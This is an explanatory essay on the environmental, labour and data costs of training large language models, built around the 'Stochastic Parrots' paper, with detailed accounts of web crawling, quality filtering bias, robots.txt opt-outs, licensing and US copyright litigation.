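# The environmental, labour and data costs of training large language models, and their bias towards English and web text

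## The argument, and the stages of training it concerns

A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on very large amounts of writing. Its developers then adapt it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Making one takes a great deal of text, electricity and human work. Since about 2019, critics have argued that developers use too much energy, rely on badly paid workers and take text without permission, and that the finished models reflect English speakers and heavy users of the web better than everyone else. The best-known statement of much of this case is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a conference paper by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. Two of the four were university linguists and two were researchers from Google's AI ethics team. The paper deals closely with some stages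 of making a model and leaves out others.

### How developers make a language model

Developers start by collecting text, most of which comes from a crawler, a program that follows links from one web page to the next and saves a copy of each. Many begin with Common Crawl, a free public archive of crawled pages, and add books, Wikipedia and computer code. Raw web pages are full of menus, adverts, duplicates and spam, so developers then filter them. Some of the filtering is simple tidying, and the rest is done by a quality filter, a rule or classifier that determines which crawled pages stay in the training corpus (the text that the model will learn from). The filter's designers have to decide what good text looks like, and part of the dispute about bias is about that decision.

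A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, the units that a model processes and generates. A token is usually a word or part of a word. For example, "training" might be one token and "unfathomable" three or four.

Pretraining comes next, the first and usually the longest stage of training. At each position in a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program looks up which token really came next and computes a penalty:

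loss = −log p(actual next token)

The lower the probability the model gave that token, the larger the penalty. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives one of 4.6. The program then makes small changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that the penalty would have been slightly lower, and moves on to more text. A modern model has billions of parameters or more, and its developers repeat this process over trillions of tokens.

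Much of the attraction of this training was that nobody has to label anything, because the answers are already in the text. Bender and colleagues cite ELMo, an early pretrained system. On the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence, a program using ELMo needed only 1% of the labelled examples to match the score that a comparable program without it reached on 10%. Making ELMo's type of network bigger brought no noticeable gain, but the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, kept improving as developers added parameters and text, so they competed on size. Mitchell (2024), one of the paper's authors, described the resulting demand for data and computing in testimony to the US Senate. Neural networks needed a lot of both to work well, so researchers turned to blog posts, social media conversations and online photo albums, and Mitchell at one point kept a secret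 cluster of eight GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) in a closet.

After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape how the model behaves. People write good answers for it to imitate, or compare two of its answers and mark the better one. Where a computer can check the result, as with code that has to pass a test, a program can calculate a reward instead. The human work is called annotation, which means labelling, writing, rating or checking data used to train or test a model. Some annotation happens outside post-training, since people also label hateful or sexual text so that filters can learn to recognise it.

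Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular model answers an enormous number of requests. Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that, for models in commercial use, inference might use far more computing than training in the long run, and that a model needing a lot of computing to train but little to run could then be the better choice.

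### Four premises

The paper's subject is text and size. Its authors define a language model broadly, as any system that learns to predict a token from the text around it, and ask how big such a system ought to get. As far as it concerns cost and data, their case rests on four premises, though the numbering is not theirs:

1. What a model costs in energy, emissions and money grows with its size.
2. Web text over-represents the views of people in a dominant social position, and collecting more of it does not cure this.
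3. Beyond a certain size, nobody can properly document a dataset.
4. The people who bear the costs are mostly not the people who get the benefits.

They conclude that researchers should weigh these costs before building anything, and should stop treating more parameters and text as the main way to improve language technology. The phrase "stochastic parrots" belongs to a separate argument about whether models understand language, and none of the four premises depends on that argument.

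Language models grew quickly. In 2019 Google's BERT, a model that fills in missing words, had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. By early 2021 Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes, about 4,600 times the parameters and 47 times the text. For emissions the paper relies on earlier estimates by Strubell and colleagues. It also cites a 2018 OpenAI analysis in which the computing used for the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. The authors are concerned about money as well as carbon, because high prices limit who can do the research and which languages get the best tools.

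The amount of arithmetic in a training run grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, but only if the model uses every parameter for every token. Switch-C routes each token through a small part of the network, so its parameter count greatly overstates the computation it needs. The premise is therefore safer as a claim about computation than as one about parameters, though the carbon emitted for a given amount of computation still depends on the chips and the source of electricity.

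The most detailed part of the paper argues that web text over-represents dominant views through several effects that build on one another. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online, and some groups of internet users write more than others. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 8.8 to 15% were women or girls. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 Pew survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Harassment then drives some people off. The paper cites an ethnographic study of Twitter that describes several cases where the company suspended people who had received death threats while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. People who leave and set up their own sites, such as a circle of older bloggers writing against ageism,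 are harder for a crawler to find because fewer pages link to them. Finally, quality filters such as those behind GPT-3 may remove minority communities' own pages along with the junk.

Each step is plausible, and several are supported by figures, but those figures describe who takes part rather than what opinions they hold. Reddit users, for example, chose the links for GPT-2's data but mostly did not write the linked pages. Bender and colleagues also claim that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the general population. They infer this from who takes part and what gets filtered, without counting how often such views appear in a sample of the data. Such a count is possible, and the premise should be judged on that kind of evidence.

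The authors also argue that a corpus captures language at one point in time, while social movements change how people talk. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote up police shootings faster and improved the articles on older ones. A model trained on earlier text keeps the earlier framing, a risk the paper calls "value-lock". The authors doubted that even large corporations could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. That prediction has held up less well than the rest of the argument, since the leading companies now release new models several times a year, though not always trained from scratch.

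Documenting a dataset means recording where the text came from, why its makers chose it, what it contains and whom its errors might hurt. Without such a record, outsiders cannot trace a bias to its source or hold anyone to account for it. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for when a dataset is both undocumented and "too large to document post hoc". The word "debt" comes from software, where programmers who skip documentation have to make up for it later, but with a dataset that large, this may never be possible.

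At six bytes to an English word, 250 words a minute and 1,800 working hours a year, one person would need about 100 years to read BERT's 16 gigabytes of training text and about 3,500 to read GPT-3's 570 gigabytes. A program can count languages, websites or slurs across a whole corpus without anyone reading it, so whether the premise holds depends on what documentation has to achieve. Size is only an inconvenience if a list of sources and some statistics will do. But if somebody has to have considered what the text says about whom, even BERT's corpus was probably too big, and the problem began before these models were called large.

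**Who is harmed and who benefits.** In its most quoted passage on climate, the paper asks whether it is fair that people in the Maldives and Sudan should "pay the environmental price" of ever larger English models, when nobody is producing similar models for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic. The paper cites a forecast that the Maldives will probably be under water by 2100, and floods in Sudan had hit more than 800,000 people in 2020. Only 7% of GPT-3's training data was in languages other than English. The paper also mentions work that goes against this trend, above all Masakhane, which develops machine translation for African languages together with their speakers and without terabytes of text. It makes the same point about rich countries, where the people who buy voice assistants are mostly well off and speak a variety of a language that the device can handle.

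A sceptic can object that no single training run warms the planet enough for anyone in the Maldives to notice, so it is an overstatement to say that people there are harmed. I think the best reply is that small burdens add up across an industry, and that imposing even a small one on people who get nothing in return requires some justification. The strength of this reply still depends on how large the emissions are.

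### Which premises evidence can settle

Measurement can settle the claim about cost almost entirely, since developers can report kilowatt-hours, tonnes and dollars. Over-representation is measurable too, once someone has chosen what a corpus ought to represent. A corpus that represented everyone who writes English would look very different from one that represented everyone alive, and counting web pages can't determine which to aim for. The claim about documentation is practical and depends on a threshold that people have to set by judgement. Researchers can find out who suffers from climate change and which languages have working models, but whether it is unfair that some people bear the harms while others benefit is a moral question.

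The conclusion also needs the moral premise that the burden of proof lies with those who want to build the larger model, which Bender and colleagues never set out as a premise. Someone who accepts the other four premises can still think the benefits outweigh the harms.

### What the authors recommend

They first recommend considering environmental and financial costs before choosing a project, and judging models on efficiency as well as accuracy. They want developers to select text for a purpose instead of scraping whatever is easy to get and filtering it afterwards. Developers should also budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as that budget can cover. Taken literally, this rule would probably have prevented GPT-3 and the large models that followed. They also suggest "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to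 the causes. Finally, they recommend early consultation with the people a system will affect, including those who never use it.

The paper considers the objection that giving up on larger models might hurt the people it wants to protect. Better language models have improved speech recognition, and with it the automatic captions that deaf people can use. The paper replies that the largest models are too slow for live captioning anyway, that there are other ways to improve speech recognition, and that if large models did prove essential, researchers could look for ways to keep that use while limiting the harm from machine-written text. This reply is reasonable for captions in 2021, but it does less to answer the general worry, because it offers an alternative for one application and a general-purpose model has many.

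The paper surveys existing work and argues for a position. It describes itself as a "critical overview" and contains no new experiments. Its figures come from other people's studies, so each premise is about as strong as the studies that support it.

The paper became famous before it was published. Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, tweeted on 2 December 2020 that the company had fired her after a dispute over the paper, as Tech Brew (2021) reported; Google called it a resignation. Google had asked her to retract the paper or remove its employees' names, and Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI, said that it "didn't meet our bar for publication", according to *Stochastic parrot*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Google later also dismissed Mitchell, who is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender (2022), in the slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credits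 three other contributors who are not listed as authors on the published paper.

### The missing argument about labour

The paper does not mention annotation workers. In an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender said that the authors had missed both the exploitation of data workers and what Bender calls data theft, a description that developers reject. This was partly because, as Bender recalled, most language models in late 2020 were components of larger systems for transcription or translation, and the authors doubted that people would want much machine-written text. But Bender pointed out that Fort, Adda and Cohen had already written in 2011 about exploitation in crowd work, the small online tasks that computational linguists relied on for their data.

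Other writers made most of the labour argument. A letter to AI companies about data workers' conditions (Office of Senator Markey, 2023) cited in its footnotes Gray, Miceli and Hara, who study this work, as well as the labour-standards project Fairwork and the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the 2021 paper also took up the subject. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2023 by DAIR, Gebru's research institute, answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and urged regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In her February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) listed "ghost work", the hidden human labour behind automated services, among the ways in which the AI business dehumanises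 people.

Bender returned to the omission in a June 2026 interview with the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. According to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender sets the record straight on stochastic parrots* (2026), she named exploitative data labour, together with the large-scale use of creative and intellectual work for training, as one major harm that the paper had left out. That adds two claims to the original four: that developers underpay and mistreat annotators, and that they take text they have no right to. Pay slips and contracts can provide evidence of annotators' pay and conditions, but whether developers had a right to the text is partly a question for the courts.

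## How web text is collected and filtered

Bender and colleagues argued that people in less powerful positions become less well represented at every step between writing something and having a model learn from it. In 2021 hardly anyone had measured this effect. Nobody knew, for instance, what GPT-3's filter had removed besides junk. Researchers have since measured several of the steps, and their results support some of the argument and complicate the rest.

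Suppose a jewellery designer in Manila has a web page about how she makes her earrings, mostly in English but with a paragraph or two in Tagalog. Before a model can learn from that page, a crawler has to find it and a program has to extract the text. The text then has to pass a language check, a set of cleaning rules and usually a quality filter.

### Getting into the archive

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus" that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Of 175,000 randomly chosen pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. The Philippines hosted about 0.1% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria about 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers.

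Where a website is hosted doesn't reliably show where its author lives, since a designer in Manila may well rent space on an American server. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) instead used software to extract site owners' locations and occupations from the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl. The US and the UK were the most common locations, but India was third, ahead of Canada and Australia. The hosting figures therefore probably exaggerate the imbalance between countries, though it is real.

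Common Crawl is a small Californian nonprofit. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google, worried that Google's data would make it a "monopoly of innovation" (Baack, 2024, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*). For most of its history, its users were mainly researchers from various fields. According to a Mozilla Foundation count cited by Common Crawl, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of the archive. Common Crawl estimates in a blog post that it supplies 70 to 90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. This estimate is hard to check because several of the biggest developers also run their own crawlers and publish little about their data.

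The archive is not a copy of the web. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Baack quotes its main engineer, who calls that idea "absolutely not true". Which part of the web it holds depends a good deal on links. Common Crawl ranks websites by harmonic centrality, which measures how few links it takes to get to a site from everywhere else:

centrality of a site = sum, over all other sites, of 1 / (links on the shortest path to it)

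A site that links directly to the designer's site adds 1 to her score, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no path to hers adds nothing. One link from a well-connected site therefore raises her score a lot, while blogs that mostly link to one another score low.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from Common Crawl, tested the effect of this ranking. In a simulated crawl of 10% of the pages in a sample, visiting sites in order of centrality reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .ph), compared with 422 in random order. This supports the claim that following links narrows the part of the web that a crawl covers.

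Ostendorff also found almost no relationship, across 5.65 million sites, between how thoroughly Common Crawl had covered a site and how many of its pages a modern quality filter would keep (a correlation of −0.08). Ostendorff estimated that one 2024 crawl had skipped 58 million good pages whose addresses it already knew. Many of them belonged to news publishers and scholarly repositories, and 23% were on sites ending in .uk. British newspapers are not the marginal voices that Bender and colleagues were worried about. However, the estimate assumes that a site's skipped pages are as good as its fetched ones, and it leaves out every page whose address the crawler never learned, which would include pages on sites that nobody links to.

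### From web page to plain text

Suppose the crawler does find the designer's site. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced C4, lists the rules that the dataset's makers applied to the extracted text. They kept only lines ending in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, and only pages with at least five sentences. They dropped any page with a curly bracket, because that usually means computer code. The designer's photographs would already have been lost when the text was extracted, and her price list would now lose nearly every line for lack of punctuation.

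Lucy and colleagues tested a similar set of rules, which DeepMind wrote for its model Gopher. The rules check a page's length, its repetitions and symbols, and whether it contains enough common words such as "the" and "with". The rules removed 42% of pages from the sites of jewellery designers and 16% of those from counsellors. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia.

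Geography matters more in language identification. A language detector compares a page's letter sequences with those of languages it has learned and returns a probability for each language. C4 includes only pages given a probability of at least 0.99 for English, so two paragraphs of Tagalog could exclude the designer's entire page. One detector that Lucy and colleagues tested removed pages from English-language sites in Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from such sites in Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed languages, while others were in English but were misclassified because they contained foreign names, places and products. Asian sites still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and page length, though a country's wealth had no significant effect. The true losses are probably larger, because the study began with pages that another detector had already accepted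 as English.

Developers also remove duplicates, often as the last step. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that does this in two ways. MinHash reduces each document to a short fingerprint, and documents with similar fingerprints probably share most of their phrases. A separate search finds long identical passages. C4 follows a simpler rule and keeps only one copy of any three-sentence passage. Removing duplicates should mostly reduce text that many sites copy, such as press releases, so it might slightly increase the share of original writing from small sites. The audits by Dodge and by Lucy did not test this.

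### C4's list of banned words

The C4 rule that drew the most criticism removes a whole page if it contains any of about 400 words on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was created to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Bender and colleagues expected it to remove writing by and for LGBTQ people, since it includes words such as "twink" that those communities use about themselves. Dodge and colleagues tested this by rebuilding C4 without the list and comparing the two versions.

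The word list removed 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but those pages held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (21%). Long pages are more likely to contain a listed word, and a single match removes the whole page, even if it is a long medical article. When researchers clustered 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics.

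Dodge and colleagues then looked for 22 kinds of identity term and found that mentions of sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. In a small sample that they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. The list removed a lot of harmless writing, though most of the pages in this sample were the kind C4's makers wanted to keep out.

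For dialect, the researchers used a program that had learned from 60 million tweets and US census data to assign each page to its most likely variety of English:

| Variety of English | Share of its pages that the list removed | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The last column matters at least as much as the 42% that people usually quote. The figures imply that African American English made up only about 0.11% of pages even without the word list. The list made a severe shortage worse, but most of the shortage had other causes. Some of it may be an artefact of the program, since people who write in dialect on Twitter may use standard English on a website. C4's other cleaning rules could also have contributed. They removed 86% of the tokens in that month's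 English pages before the word list was applied, and Dodge and colleagues did not break that loss down by dialect.

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists, but some developers still use them. *Fietje* (2024), a paper on a small Dutch model, prints a list that includes "zak", an insult that is also the ordinary Dutch word for a bag. The model's developers accepted the loss of harmless text because they were only further training an existing model. They planned to refine the list and add other methods, such as automatic classifiers.

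### The GPT-3 filter

OpenAI's researchers wanted to identify good web pages without reading them. For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, collected millions of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, which they took as a sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. They called this collection WebText. GPT-3 needed far more text, so its developers trained a classifier to find pages in Common Crawl that resembled WebText, Wikipedia or books.

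The classifier gives each page a score between 0 and 1, according to how much its words and phrases resemble those favoured sources rather than a random crawled page. The developers then added some chance, so that a few low-scoring pages would get through. They drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small numbers and occasionally large ones, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus its score. This works out as

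probability of keeping a page = (2 − score)^(−α)

where α sets the strictness. GPT-3's developers used α = 9. A page scoring 0.9 then has a 42% chance of staying, a page scoring 0.5 has a 2.6% chance, and one scoring 0 has a chance of about 1 in 500. The makers of *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus that copied the method, used α = 3 and kept 24% of their pages, where α = 9 would have kept 6%. They picked that setting because it gave them the amount of text they needed. How good a page had to be depended on how much text they wanted.

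*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are a good choice because they are all the same kind of writing by authors of about the same age, and a school's postcode can be matched with census figures on the people who live nearby.

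Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county. A doubling of local house prices, or an extra 17 percentage points of adults with degrees, went with an average score one point higher. These effects add up for a poor rural school, but together the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample left out schools without a newspaper website, which are probably the poorest.

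Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The subject and pronouns of the designer's account of how she makes her earrings would both lower its score.

High scores did not match other measures of quality either. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than the amateur fan fiction used for comparison. In 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, the question a student answered predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did.

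Lucy and colleagues saw the same pattern on a much larger scale. They built a classifier with the same mix of favoured sources as GPT-3's. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of pages removed a third of those from home inspectors' sites, while keeping only the top 10% retained 38% of those from news correspondents' sites. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored slightly lower overall. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages. Topic affected quality scores more than region did, and the social skew seems to come largely from different people writing about different things.

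### How small differences add up

A page that survives the filters still doesn't count equally with every other page. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives the mixture on which OpenAI trained the model:

| Source | Share of training | Times the model saw each token, on average | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
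| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |
| Books, first collection | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books, second collection | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the average Wikipedia token almost eight times as often as on the average Common Crawl token. This uneven sampling explains why people disagree about how much of GPT-3's training data came from Common Crawl. It made up 82% of the text OpenAI had collected but only 60% of the text used in training.

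A filter changes a group's share of a corpus only if it keeps a different proportion of that group's pages than of other pages. Suppose a crawl holds 900 pages by group A and 100 by group B. A language detector keeps 90% of A's pages and 70% of B's, and a quality filter then keeps 50% of A's remaining pages and 30% of B's. This leaves 405 pages by A and 21 by B, so B's share falls from 10% to about 5%.

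| Stage | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After the language detector | 810 | 70 | 8.0% |
| After the quality filter | 405 | 21 | 4.9% |

Suppose group A wrote 90% of the crawled pages and group B wrote 10%. The first filter keeps 90% of A's pages and 70% of B's, and the second keeps 50% of A's remaining pages and 30% of B's. The ratio of B's pages to A's therefore falls from 1/9 to 1/9 × 70/90 × 30/50 = 21/405. Neither filter seems extreme by itself, but together they cut B's share of the crawl by about half, from 10% to 4.9%. If the crawl supplies 60% of the training text and curated sources supply the rest, and B wrote 1% of the curated text, B's share of the training text is 0.6 × 4.9% + 0.4 × 1%, or 3.4%.

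The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows why modest effects like those in the school newspaper study can still matter. All three studies audited one filter at a time, which doesn't show how much text the filters remove together. Pages that pass one filter may be unusually likely to pass the next, in which case multiplying separately measured pass rates would overstate the loss.

### Newer filters, rewritten text and licences

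Most developers of open corpora still filter Common Crawl with a classifier, but they have changed what they select for. FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 corpus from the AI company Hugging Face, contains pages selected for their educational value. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC combines several classifiers and sorts pages into five grades, and IBM's GneissWeb (2025) has separate classifiers for science, technology, medicine and education. DCLM, an open research corpus, uses a classifier trained on good examples from two sources. One is a set of instructions and answers written largely by AI models. The other is the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", so Reddit users still influence which text is selected.

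Quality classifiers disagree about which pages are high quality. Ostendorff ran ten of them on about three million pages. Nemotron-CC's scores matched GneissWeb's ratings of websites fairly well, with correlations of about 0.5, but DCLM's scores did not match them at all (−0.06). DCLM's classifier gave websites in other languages a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005, while Nemotron-CC's quality classifier scored English sites higher. Both were trained on English examples, so their scores for other languages may mean very little. Ostendorff acknowledges that a "high-quality" page is one that somebody expects to improve a model's test results.

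Ostendorff also proposes using a classifier earlier, during crawling. A crawler would fetch three pages from each site, score them, and fetch more only from sites that scored high. In simulations this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every site equally. The crawler might then stop after three pages of the designer's site. Ostendorff warns that the method could reduce the coverage of languages and regions that the classifiers score badly. It would also make audits harder, because nobody could examine pages that were never fetched. Dodge and colleagues could study what C4's word list removed only because Common Crawl had kept those pages.

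Many developers now add synthetic text, which a language model writes. Often the model rewrites crawled pages, as in Nemotron-CC, to clean up the prose or turn it into questions and answers. This could save some pages that a filter would otherwise discard for clumsy writing, along with the knowledge they contain. But the subject matter still comes from pages that a crawler reached, and the wording comes from a model trained on earlier web corpora. Such a model would quite likely turn a page in African American English into standard English. Earlier corpora also contained machine-written text. The website that contributed the most text to C4 was Google's patent search, and more than a tenth of C4's patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of those were probably machine translations.

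Licensed text comes directly from the publisher instead of through a crawler, but the sellers include news publishers and Reddit, sources that were already weighted heavily in GPT-3's training. Racial minorities were also underrepresented in American newsrooms, making up 17% of staff in 2018 compared with 37% of the US population.

On this evidence, the newer methods mostly preserve the web's skew. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, checked this directly by counting American and British spellings in six corpora. The American form made up 75% of cases in C4 and 77% in both RefinedWeb and a sample of Dolma, a 2024 corpus. These figures show no sign of the bias shrinking, but spelling is only one narrow kind of bias, and even the newest of those corpora predates much of the shift to synthetic text.

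### The case for filtering

Developers reply that nobody could train a good model on the raw crawl, and no critic in this debate seriously proposes training on all of it. According to C4's makers, most of the text that Common Crawl extracts isn't natural language. GPT-3's developers found that unfiltered or lightly filtered crawl data tended to be lower in quality than curated text.

Experimental evidence also suggests that quality classifiers help. Ostendorff describes a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, who simulated different ways of crawling a collection of 900 million pages and trained models on the results. Choosing pages by classifier score gave 95.3% of the performance of an ideal selection, compared with 78.1% for choosing at random and 69.5% for choosing the pages with the most incoming links.

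*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested GPT-3's filtering method at six levels of strictness, training a model of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of filtered text each time. Beyond a certain point, stricter filtering made the models worse, possibly because the highest-scoring pages share only surface features with the favoured sources. Developers therefore have good evidence for moderate filtering, but some of the pages they discard may still be useful, and a model with better test scores may not serve everyone better.

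The evidence that filters remove abuse is weaker. C4's word list removed a lot of sexual material, but a text can be hateful without containing any listed word. Baack describes criticism that popular filtered versions of Common Crawl still contain harmful content. A classifier that scores the whole page should do better than a word list, if someone checks which harmless pages it removes.

Some writers would be glad to have their work left out of training data, but the filters cannot detect that preference.

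## Permission, copyright and records of training text

A website owner who wants to turn a crawler away usually does it with robots.txt, a small text file at the top level of the site. Crawlers are supposed to read this file before they fetch anything else. To keep Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, off her whole site, the jewellery designer in Manila would write two lines:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
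```

The convention dates from 1994, when site owners worried about badly written crawlers overloading their servers. Compliance is voluntary, so a crawler's operator can ignore the file and download the pages anyway. The designer also has to know the name of each crawler she wants to refuse, because banning them all would also remove her site from search engines. Her two lines don't affect the copies that Common Crawl saved in earlier years.

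Crawlers also cost money to serve. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular articles in data centres near its readers, but crawlers also request obscure pages that only the central servers hold. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, found in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, at a cost of more than $5,000. Not all of this traffic is for training, since chatbots also fetch pages to answer questions. A shared archive such as Common Crawl reduces the load, because one visit can supply many developers.

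### How much text owners have closed off

The main study of these refusals is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. They traced changes to the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In the year from 2023 to 2024, owners used robots.txt to close off about 5% of all the text in C4, and about 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

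The 5% and 45% figures differ partly because they count different kinds of refusal. A crawler can obey robots.txt automatically, while terms of service are written in legal language that somebody has to interpret. The two often conflict on the same site. Many robots.txt files are also incomplete. Of the sites that refused any of the AI organisations in the study, 91.5% refused OpenAI and 83.4% refused Common Crawl, but many left out Google, Meta and Cohere. Some files named crawlers that the companies did not recognise. An owner who blocks OpenAI but not Meta probably objects to Meta's crawling too, so the files are likely to understate how many owners object.

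The number of sites refusing AI crawlers has kept growing, at least among news sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to almost 60% in May 2025. Among sites known for misinformation, the share was 9.1%. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Its servers can turn a crawler away, which a robots.txt file can't do.

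These refusals change the mix of text available to developers who respect them. Suppose a crawl contains 90 pages from reputable news sites and 10 from misinformation sites. If 60% of the reputable pages and 9% of the misinformation pages drop out, about 36 and 9 remain, and misinformation's share doubles from 10% to 20%. This example overstates the effect on any one crawler, because the 60% includes sites that block only some crawlers. Still, the refusals do seem to increase misinformation's share, and quality filters may not correct this, since the classifier Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt could not distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones.

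It's less clear that the remaining text represents people worse. News publishers were already among the best-represented sources, so when they leave, hobbyists and small businesses make up a larger share of what remains. But the people whose text remains have not necessarily agreed to its use. If nobody has told the designer about CCBot, her page is still in the corpus because she didn't know how to refuse.

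### Buying text and pirating it

Developers with enough money can pay for some of the missing text. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the newspaper's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters reported that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for posts that Reddit's users wrote. Book authors have had smaller offers. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence to an AI company, with the same amount going to the publisher. Small developers and university researchers can't afford these prices, so refusals hurt them most.

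Other developers took books from pirate libraries, websites that distribute copyrighted books and papers for free. The Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from one such source. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It later bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Authors got the royalty on a single copy if Anthropic bought their book new, and nothing if it bought the book second-hand or pirated it. They may also have lost a licence fee, if training requires a licence.

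### Fair use in American courts

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier used, and the effect on the market for it. In AI cases, the parties argue mostly about purpose and market effect. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* describes the central question as whether models help people create new expression and serve a distinct purpose, or substitute for the works they learned from. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) counted 128 US copyright lawsuits against AI companies by 19 July 2026.

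The best-known ruling came in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors filed in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on their books was fair use. He also held that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a "central library", whether or not it ever trained on them. *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that a trial over damages could have cost the company hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of a US copyright case.

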